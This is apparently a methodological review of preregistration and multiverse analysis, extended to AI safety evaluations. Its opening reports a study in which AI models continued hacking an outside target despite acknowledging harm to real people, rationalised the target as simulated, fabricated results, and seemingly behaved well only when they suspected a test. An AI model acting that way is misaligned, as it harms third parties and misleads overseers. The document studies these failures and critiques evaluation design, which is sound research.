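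Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. Järviniemi and colleagues reported both versions, so readers can see how much the choice of question matters.

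A second experiment tested whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The researchers used an AI system to generate 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran each two to five times per model. The table shows the rate at which each model tried to attack an outside target and the main difficulty in interpreting that rate.

| Model | Runs | Attempted attack | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Sometimes described outside services as simulated |
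| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Ran out of working memory in 153 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that its results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Also ran the simulations and scored them |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | More likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test |
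| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | More likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm, for stopping |

Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing in later Claude models shows progress, because the newer models may have behaved well only when they recognised a test. GPT-5.5's clean result is also weak evidence of restraint if the model stopped mainly because it saw no workable route.

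The investigation largely meets the demand for controls and rates. The researchers changed one kind of information in measured steps, repeated every condition and compared several models. Because the first experiment began with a real event, nobody can dismiss the behaviour as the product of an invented plot. However, the rates do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because every scenario was a hacking challenge with safeguards off. In the 100 generated cases, the model also began with an account of its earlier failures, which may have pushed it towards extreme measures.

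The explanation is less well supported than the rates. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument after reading the models' answers, then counted how often each appeared. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which fits their explanation. But that conclusion was false, and readers notice bad arguments more easily when the conclusion is false. It would be a fairer test to date the list and then apply it to new answers, including some from cases where the target really was simulated.

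The dessert example suggests another control. Mythos 5 resumed each replay with an attack already planned, so it may have persisted because it tends to continue any plan, harmful or not, despite new information. Researchers could give it a harmless plan, add the same number of corrections and see whether it persists just as often.

Neither organisation was a neutral investigator. AISI had a reason to stress the model's faults because it had left its test connected to the internet, while Anthropic had a reason to stress the test's set-up. AISI acknowledged that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and it agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Both organisations published their analyses on the same day.

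## What preregistration has done in medicine and psychology

Preregistration has by far the longest record of the three remedies. In medicine, researchers enter a trial in a public registry and name its outcomes, the measures they will use to judge the treatment. Psychologists more often post a dated plan for a single study. Both fields adopted preregistration because published results looked much better than the research behind them.

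### The antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plans in advance and all the results afterwards. The FDA's files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to check the published record of 12 antidepressants, which companies had tested in 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

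*Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, reports that the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and that 37 of those 38 were published in journals. Of the 36 trials the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 remained unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published ones conveyed a positive result. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94 per cent) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51 per cent) by the FDA's count. The drugs did beat placebo in the FDA's files, but by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 in the journals.

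Both sets of figures come from the same trials, so differences between drugs, patients or decades cannot explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show who caused the gap, since companies may have withheld poor results and journals may have rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, after journals and US law had begun to require trial registration. Journal articles reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47 per cent) as negative, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. The articles overstated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, and by about zero when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

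Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting anyway. Of the 30 newer trials they list, all 22 with a registry number were published in a journal. Six of the eight without one were not, and all six were negative. This is weak evidence at best that registration improved reporting, because five of the six tested the same drug and the unregistered trials may have been older.

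Registered trials could also still be reported selectively. Two registered trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had negative results. Researchers published them only as a pooled analysis, in which a different method of handling patients who dropped out made the combined result significant.

### US heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much larger change in 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

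These were different trials from different decades, so many things besides registration could have changed. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials compared new treatments with stronger alternatives, but about the same share used a placebo (60 per cent before and 64 per cent after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline.

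The trials also differed in the type of outcome they used. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured success by an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such signs are usually easier to improve than rates of heart attack or death. But among the trials that measured illness or death, the share showing a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcome type cannot be the main explanation.

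The dates are a more serious reason to doubt that registration deserves the credit. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. Registering at that stage could have stopped them from switching the main outcome after seeing the final results, but it could not have committed them to an outcome before the trial began.

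The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other measures. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to promote whichever measure did best, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have claimed success, close to the earlier 57 per cent. This shows that the earlier researchers could have selected their outcomes this way, but it doesn't show that they did.

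### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

Psychologists have tried two forms of preregistration. In the ordinary form, researchers post a plan and later submit the finished paper to a journal, which can still reject it for a dull result. In a registered report, before anyone collects data, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, researchers can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, though they may add analyses they thought of later.

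*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

A little arithmetic shows why 96 per cent is hard to believe. In an unselected set of studies, the expected share of positive results is

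(power × share of hypotheses that are true) + (0.05 × share that are false)

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need an average power of 96 per cent to get positive results 96 per cent of the time, and psychology is notorious for low power. If power were 80 per cent and half the hypotheses were true, the expected rate would be 42.5 per cent, about the same as in the registered reports.

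Selective reporting may explain only part of the 52-point gap. Researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt the hypothesis, for example to repeat a famous experiment they suspect was a fluke. Registered reports also both restrict the analysis and guarantee publication, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, came closer to isolating the first. They left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies from the same years that had no preregistration. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but found almost no difference, 69 per cent against 68. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but this difference was not significant.

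Two earlier studies, one by Toth and colleagues and one by Schäfer and Schwarz, combined both kinds of preregistration and found gaps of intermediate size. The table shows the share of positive results in each comparison.

| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
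| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary only | 69% | 68% |

We would expect this pattern if the journal's promise to publish accounted for most of the effect. But the teams also counted results differently. Scheel and colleagues scored only the first hypothesis in each paper, which authors have most reason to want confirmed. Van den Akker and colleagues scored the planned hypotheses in the preregistered papers and nearly every result in the others, including minor ones. If minor results are positive less often, this method would hide a real difference.

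Their result is also compatible with a moderate effect, since the 99 per cent confidence interval for the rate of positive results in preregistered studies runs from about 55 to 79 per cent. Reviews that cite the study in support of preregistration can point out that the preregistered studies more often justified their sample size with a power calculation (55 per cent against 23) and had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116). Those are real advantages, though they may arise because more careful researchers choose to preregister. Van den Akker and colleagues found no convincing evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking.

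### Trials that switched outcomes anyway

A registered plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They found that 58 of 67 trials (87 per cent) had left out a planned outcome, moved it between the main and secondary lists, or added a new one without saying so. On average, each trial had 5.4 undeclared new outcomes.

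The 87 per cent figure uses the strictest of several possible standards, under which a trial failed if it left out even one secondary outcome. Thirteen trials, or 19 per cent, failed to report a planned primary outcome, a more serious fault. The team did not judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. An earlier review that they cite found that, in studies that had checked, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials.

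Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs, at least online. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days.

Editors at *Annals* replied that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The first point is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because the reporting standard the team applied lets researchers change an outcome if they declare the change. The team counted declared changes as correct. Researchers had declared only about 14 per cent of the new outcomes.

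The editors had a better point when they called registry entries vague and sometimes out of date. The team used a registry entry only when it could find no plan from before the trial, but it had to do so for 38 of the 67 trials. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period. Such a trial has no single plan to compare with the paper, and the team argued that the paper should report this.

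### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to show how well preregistration could work when combined with large samples and open methods. Four laboratories tested 16 new findings, repeated one another's experiments and reported that 86 per cent of the repeats succeeded. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a later project, put the rate for 164 published papers at about half. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* promoted the Protzko paper as evidence that rigour works. The centre campaigns for preregistration, and its executive director co-wrote the Protzko paper.

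Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, then looked for the plan. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they reported that the researchers had not preregistered the key analyses, although the paper said they had. The project had originally set out to study whether effects shrink when scientists keep investigating them, rather than replicability. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), the critics also objected that the design could not show what had caused the high success rate.

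The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes a notice that cites misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, incomplete reporting, and outcomes and analyses chosen "with knowledge of the data". Hullman had reviewed the case for the journal and supported retraction. She discloses that she had already criticised the paper on the blog.

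Someone replying to her post points out that many published papers have similar faults and that journals almost never retract them. This paper probably received more scrutiny because of its subject. Its retraction removes some evidence for preregistration but does not show that preregistration fails. Reviewers and readers had taken the authors' word that a plan existed, and the critics could disprove this because the project's files were public.

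### What makes a registry work

Medicine had a public registry for several years before most researchers used it. In 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner and colleagues note that registrations rose by 73 per cent within five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post basic results, which makes it harder to hide a trial with unwelcome results.

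Economics shows that a registry may achieve little by itself. Collins's *the preregistration halo* cites a 2020 study of the field's main registry. The study found that researchers left more than 90 per cent of randomised trials unregistered, and registered only half of the rest before the experiment began.

Legal duties also need enforcement. By the time of Turner's 2022 study, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected under the 2007 law, and many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

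Finally, someone must have the time and authority to compare the plan with the paper. The FDA has both, because its staff receive the plans and companies need its approval. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the Oxford team that any interested reader could make the comparison. It took the team one to seven hours per trial, and few doctors would spend that long on one article.

### Vague plans and weak designs

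Critics of preregistration object that a plan can be too vague to restrict the researcher. A researcher who promises to measure "recovery" can still choose the scale and the date of measurement after seeing the results. Registered reports address this problem best, because reviewers can demand details before they accept the plan. With ordinary preregistration, readers have to check the plan themselves.

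Others worry that a fixed plan will force researchers to run an analysis they now know is wrong. The study by van den Akker and colleagues shows how to avoid this. After preregistering their comparison, they realised it was unfair to include hypotheses that predicted no effect. They left these out, told readers why, and also reported the original analysis, which gave almost the same result.

The most basic objection is that preregistration cannot fix a bad experiment. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* calls preregistration and similar reforms necessary but not sufficient, because a field can collect repeatable results without building a theory from them. Hullman argues that these reforms can even do harm if people treat them as a simple recipe for solid science.

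Supporters mostly accept that preregistration does not improve a poor measure or a confused question. They reply that it makes a strong-looking result harder to get from a weak study, so researchers have less reason to run one. Registered reports may also improve the design, because reviewers see it while there is still time to change it. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The researchers rated the registered reports as much more rigorous in their methods and no less original.

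## Preregistering AI evaluations

AI researchers have begun to adopt preregistration, but a plan for an AI test needs details that a plan for a drug trial does not. Vaccaro lists these details in a template in her 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper. She is more confident about the precedent from other fields than the evidence allows. One of the sources she cites to show that preregistered studies report more null results, van den Akker and colleagues, found almost no difference.

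### The fields of Vaccaro's template

Researchers using the template first record the model's exact version, the settings that control how much its replies vary, and the limits on length, time and retries. If they use an API, they add the date, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. They then copy every prompt word for word, including standing instructions and worked examples.

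The next item in a preregistration is the pilot history, which covers how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen versions of a prompt before registering one may be normal development work, but if only the registered version gave the expected pattern, readers should trust the result less.

Researchers specify the analysis by naming the primary outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support. They also decide whether to drop, retry or count refusals, garbled replies and replies blocked by a filter. This matters a great deal in safety tests, where a refusal is usually the right answer. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with ten, dropping the refusals raises its measured failure rate from 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

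If a model judge scores the replies, the researchers register its version and prompt, and what they will do if it gives no verdict. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring the same replies. The choice of method and cut-off changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two open models and two attacks, but the paper also reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found that researchers often took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it.

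Some decisions depend on early results, and the template allows for this if researchers write the decision rule in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers will switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a model scores above 90 per cent in the pilot. Finally, researchers confirm that they have not started collecting data and say where they will share the raw replies and code. They can still publish analyses they think of later if they label them as exploratory.

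### A plan for a red-team exercise

Suppose an independent group wants to know how often skilled testers can get a chatbot to help with fraud. A short registration might look like this:

| Item | What the group registers |
|---|---|
| Product | The consumer app, with filters on, through new paid accounts. If the model changes during the exercise, the group reports results before and after separately |
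| Pilot history | 40 practice conversations with an older version, used to choose the goals and not counted in the results |
| Trials | 20 fraud goals, listed word for word. Ten testers each attempt every goal, making 200 trials |
| Attempt budget | Up to 25 messages per trial. Testers may change their approach after every reply |
| Stopping rule | A trial ends when the tester declares success or has sent 25 messages. The exercise ends after 200 trials, whatever the results |
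| Scoring rule | An attack succeeds if the chatbot gives steps that a beginner could follow. Two outside scorers read each declared success, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | If the app crashes, the tester restarts the trial once. A second crash counts as a failed attack |
| Primary outcome | Confirmed successes divided by 200 |
| Other results | The number of messages sent, and the goals that at least one tester achieved |

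Suppose 30 trials succeed, after ten messages on average, and the other 170 fail after using all 25 messages. The success rate under the registered measure is 15 per cent. Without a registered plan, the developer could divide the 30 successes by the 4,550 messages and report 0.7 per cent. If the successes covered 12 of the 20 goals, a critic could report 60 per cent. With a registered plan, either side can still publish its preferred figure, but readers will know that the group had chosen a different measure in advance.

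Red-teamers need to adapt as they work, and this plan lets them write any prompt they like because it fixes only the goals, the effort and how results are counted. It would not suit open-ended exploration, in which testers don't yet know what kind of failure they are looking for. Those testers can publish what they find as evidence that a failure can happen, then register a second test to measure how often it does. Vaccaro recommends the same sequence for unexpected discoveries of any kind.

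### Cheap runs, earlier searches and shared code

The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that researchers need the restraint precisely because runs are cheap. She points out that reviews of existing studies also cost almost nothing to re-analyse, and registering them is now widely endorsed.

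Horton and colleagues' argument is reasonable when readers can repeat the test. If a critic reports that a public model fails on 60 prompts, anyone can rerun those prompts and write 60 new ones. But outsiders can't do this with a model that the developer has not released or has withdrawn. Some AI tests are also expensive because they need expert red-teamers or months of laboratory work.

A more serious problem is that a researcher can run the whole study, find the set-up that works, and then register it as if it were new. A psychologist who tried this would need new participants, who might not behave like the first group, whereas an AI researcher can send the same prompts to the same model and expect much the same result. The pilot-history field would force the researcher to lie about the search rather than just omit it. Vaccaro accepts that some people will lie, but thinks a dated record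 makes lying riskier. The deterrent depends on whether anyone can check. The company that hosts the model may have records of the earlier prompts, but it is often also the developer of the model being tested.

Rerunning shared code can confirm a score without revealing the prompts and models that the researchers tried and dropped. Vaccaro adds that busy reviewers are unlikely to test the alternatives themselves. Other researchers think sharing code is enough, because anyone can then rerun the experiment. Open files do make a registration more useful, as the Protzko case showed.

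### Registering a test before the model exists

Researchers cannot search for a flattering result on an unreleased model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol based on this fact. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register the method and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model to come out. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, for example by naming the companies and excluding small versions.

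Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. Widely used chatbots did not yet exist, so the researchers treated every "AI" label as wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs.

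The researchers tested 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, settings and whether the model received items singly or in batches. They counted a result as "hacked" if a model labelled at least 3 per cent of reviews as AI, or chose the second day in at least 53 per cent of pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also gave a false effect on the next model released.

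| Test | Hacked results | Blocked on the next model | Share blocked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5 to 87.5) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2 to 83.7) |
| Their own registered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% (about 49 to 97) |

They filed the plan for the registered test on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. The test's seven cases also count towards the first two rows, so they add little separate evidence.

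The threshold for the food diaries was low, since a model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31 per cent of the time. Only two results reached 59 per cent, the level Thomas and colleagues give for ordinary statistical significance, so many of the "hacked" results may have been noise, which is easy to block.

The paper's full tables allow a fairer check. On the food diaries, 24 per cent of all usable results crossed the bar. A configuration that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27 per cent of the time, so choosing a configuration because it had worked before gave almost no advantage, as the protocol requires. On the peer reviews, the rate was 12 per cent overall and 26 per cent after a hacked result, so some of the manipulation carried over.

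Thomas and colleagues also tried choosing the configuration strategically, for instance by registering the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60 per cent of attempts. A cheat would do better to register several plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. If each plan had an independent 27 per cent chance of carrying over, five plans would give about an 80 per cent chance that at least one did. Registries make this harder, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes plans public after a delay.

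The protocol did not hide real effects. When the researchers built sets of food diaries with a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on a second run. The drawback is having to wait for a new model, a median of about ten days in their data. Waiting without registering would not give the same protection, because a researcher could search through configurations again on the new model. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect under at least one configuration.

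Testing a claim on the next model is fair when the claim is about language models in general, such as that they flatter their users. But a developer deciding whether to release a finished model needs to know about that model, and a result from its successor would come too late. And if an attack fails on the next model, that doesn't show the original finding was false, since the company may have fixed a real weakness.

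A developer can still use part of preregistration by registering its safety tests before it finishes training the model. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar two-stage plan for predictive models. Researchers register the problem, the test data and the measure of success before training, then register the model's details before using the test data. Critics can register their prompts before a company's next launch and run them on launch day.

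### Safety thresholds as partial registrations

Some developers already commit themselves in part before they have results, through safety policies that set capability thresholds and the precautions that follow when a model reaches one. But a developer that has set a threshold must still choose which test to run, how much elicitation to use and how to combine several scores. METR's estimates of Anthropic's research speed, for example, varied widely with the method of analysis.

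Reed and colleagues would fill part of this gap by having developers publicly register their non-binding examples of worrying results in advance. For example, a company might register that it expects to raise its risk rating if a model beats human experts on four of six biology tests. It could still decide otherwise after seeing the results, but it would have to explain why to readers who knew what it had expected.

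If a company can revise a threshold, or decide by judgment whether a model has met it, readers can no longer use it to predict what the company will do. They also find it harder to tell whether the company changed the threshold because it learned something or because it wanted to suit a result. Keeping every version public, with a date and a reason for each change, would preserve some of this information.

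Fixed thresholds have drawbacks too. A test may turn out to be faulty, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Judgment can also make a company more cautious than a fixed rule would. For example, a rule based only on measurements of current models might have let Anthropic wait longer before declaring in November that it had met its threshold.

### Sealed plans for hazardous tests

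Some plans contain details that testers have good reason to withhold, such as questions about weapons. Researchers can commit to such a plan without revealing it by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file.

The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Nobody can feasibly write a second plan to match an existing hash. After the test, the researchers publish the plan or show it to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The researchers should add some random text to the plan before computing the hash, because otherwise an outsider could hash likely plans until one matched.

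Opening only some of the sealed plans would defeat this method. A developer could publish hashes for 20 plans with 20 different pass marks, then open only a plan that its model had passed. A critic could do the same with 20 scoring rules and open only the one that gave the most alarming result. Every hash would be genuine, but readers would not know what the unopened plans contained. To prevent this, researchers can number all their plans in one public list and promise to open every plan by a set date, at least to an auditor. Even then, readers cannot tell from the hashes whether someone has sealed other plans elsewhere under another name.

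Filing the plan with a trusted third party avoids some of these problems. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that national AI safety institutes host a secure registry for trials of dangerous capabilities. Only approved people would have access, and independent experts would review each method before data collection. Unlike a hash, an institute could reject a vague plan or spot a duplicate. It would also need the right to announce that a test had taken place, since otherwise a company could register a plan and then say nothing if it disliked the result.

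### AI studies registered in 2025 and 2026

The registered study most clearly relevant to AI safety is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology. It tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. For eight weeks in summer 2025, about half of the 153 participants used only the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models with some safeguards off. The team registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began, and registered the analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

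The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not significant. Some secondary results were better with AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). Using an analysis it devised after seeing the data, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

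A developer could quote the primary outcome as evidence that AI didn't help, and a critic could quote the cell culture result as evidence that it did. Readers can see from the registration which outcome was primary, but the estimate for that outcome is imprecise. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The primary result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the primary result first and then describes a "positive trend" in the other results.

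Experts disagree about how strict such a trial should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which none of the cell culture results meets. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections for multiple tests, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They also recommend that researchers who claim a model is safe show that any effect falls within limits set beforehand. Either standard is defensible if researchers register it in advance. OpenAI and Marcus would have had less to argue about in 2024 if OpenAI had registered its main measure and its correction for multiple tests.

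The Active Site team also had to change its plan after the trial ended, cutting the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original level because participants had been working with so little material. A change this late would normally be a warning sign, but the team disclosed it and made it before anyone analysing the data knew which group each participant was in, so it is unlikely to have been a way of favouring one side.

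The team protected the random assignment in a similar way. NIST publishes random numbers at set times, and the team registered in advance which times an independent statistician would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups looked convenient.

Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Recording forecasts is useful alongside preregistration because it stops people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result.

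Models also change faster than trials can run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight weeks, and the team gave participants in the AI group access to both. This made the trial more realistic, but its results do not describe one fixed set of models. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a post from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warns that rigorous long trials do not fit commercial release schedules and suggests running new trials every six months.

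Other registered studies compared AI with people or tested it in classrooms. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that the researchers registered on the OSF before collecting data. They also registered a preliminary tournament that fed into the first experiment and listed where they departed from their plans.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) had a longer history of changes. The researchers registered the trial in February 2025 and amended the plan three times, most recently in August 2026, after the third group of classes had joined. Amendments are normal in long trials, but readers need to check whether each one came before the results it affected.

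Registration dates can be harder to interpret when experiments run automatically. For *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), the researchers fixed their design in late October and submitted it to the OSF on 3 November, after most of the runs had finished. They state that they had not yet opened the outputs. Waiting to open them would protect the analysis as well as registering before the runs, but outsiders have to take the researchers' word that they waited.

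*Alignment Backfire* (2026), which examines how safety instructions affect groups of AI agents in 16 languages, shows how preregistration can limit what researchers claim. It labels its first study exploratory and links to registrations for the next three. The researchers updated one of those registrations twice because they had to use different models.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios from Anthropic's study to test a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. According to the paper, the team predicted in advance that the method would reduce harmful actions, and also decided what to conclude if no model misbehaved under ordinary prompting. None did, so the team followed its rule and reported that the scenarios could not test the method, rather than counting the good behaviour as a success.

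None of these studies is a developer's pre-release safety test of its own model or a campaign group's test of a chatbot.

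## Specification curves and multiverse analysis of AI evaluations

Multiverse analysis and specification curves report the results of every defensible combination of analysis choices. A preregistered plan records only the analysis the researchers chose before they saw the data, so readers cannot learn from it what other reasonable analyses would have found.

### The multiverse of one psychology study

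Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, introduced multiverse analysis by re-examining a study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which had reported that women's religious and political views change with the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Durante and colleagues had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, which women counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

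Steegen and colleagues listed two to five options for each decision. Where possible, they used options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, which made it difficult for that group to object that the options were unreasonable. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 versions of the data from the first experiment and 210 from the second.

The original paper reported a p-value of 0.012 for religiosity in the first experiment, but only seven of the 120 versions produced a significant result. Results were more mixed in the second experiment, where the effect was significant in 42 per cent of versions for religiosity, 49 per cent for social attitudes, 46 per cent for voting and 57 per cent for campaign donations.

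Much of the variation came from one badly worded questionnaire answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant when Steegen and colleagues classified women who gave this answer as single, but never when they classified them as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the 120 versions to 40. A red team can similarly shrink its own multiverse by deciding before the test whether a partial answer counts as harmful.

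The analysis doesn't show that Durante and her colleagues picked their version for its p-value, because someone who made the same choices for other reasons would have published the same p-value. Steegen and colleagues state that a multiverse analysis is not a test for selective reporting.

### Specification curves and the test of the whole set

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the "When I'm Sixty-Four" experiment, later developed the specification curve. They published it in *Specification curve analysis* (2020) and explained it at length in an earlier draft, *Specification Curve* (2015). A specification is one complete set of choices. They call a specification reasonable if it tests the hypothesis in question, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another specification. Researchers plot the estimates from all reasonable specifications in order of size and mark under each point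 the choices that produced it.

Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a paper which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each with a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name, and most showed more deaths, but only 37 showed a statistically significant increase. They note that critics could therefore have written nearly 1,700 letters against the claim, and supporters could have written 37 in its favor.

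If names had no effect, and each test had a 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive in the predicted direction, the tests would produce about 43 such results on average. A count of 37 is therefore no sign of an effect. A higher count would not have proved one either, because every specification uses the same storms. One very deadly hurricane that happened to have a feminine name would raise hundreds of estimates together, so by chance alone one set of storms might give no significant results and another several hundred.

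Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffle the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact, and run all 1,728 specifications again. They repeat this many times to see what curves chance produces when names have no effect. If a summary of the real curve, such as its median, is more extreme than that of 95 per cent of the shuffled curves, the specifications as a whole are evidence of an effect. When nothing in the data resembles random assignment, they use bootstrapping, a related resampling method. *Specification curve analysis* applies the approach to three findings from two papers and concludes that one is robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

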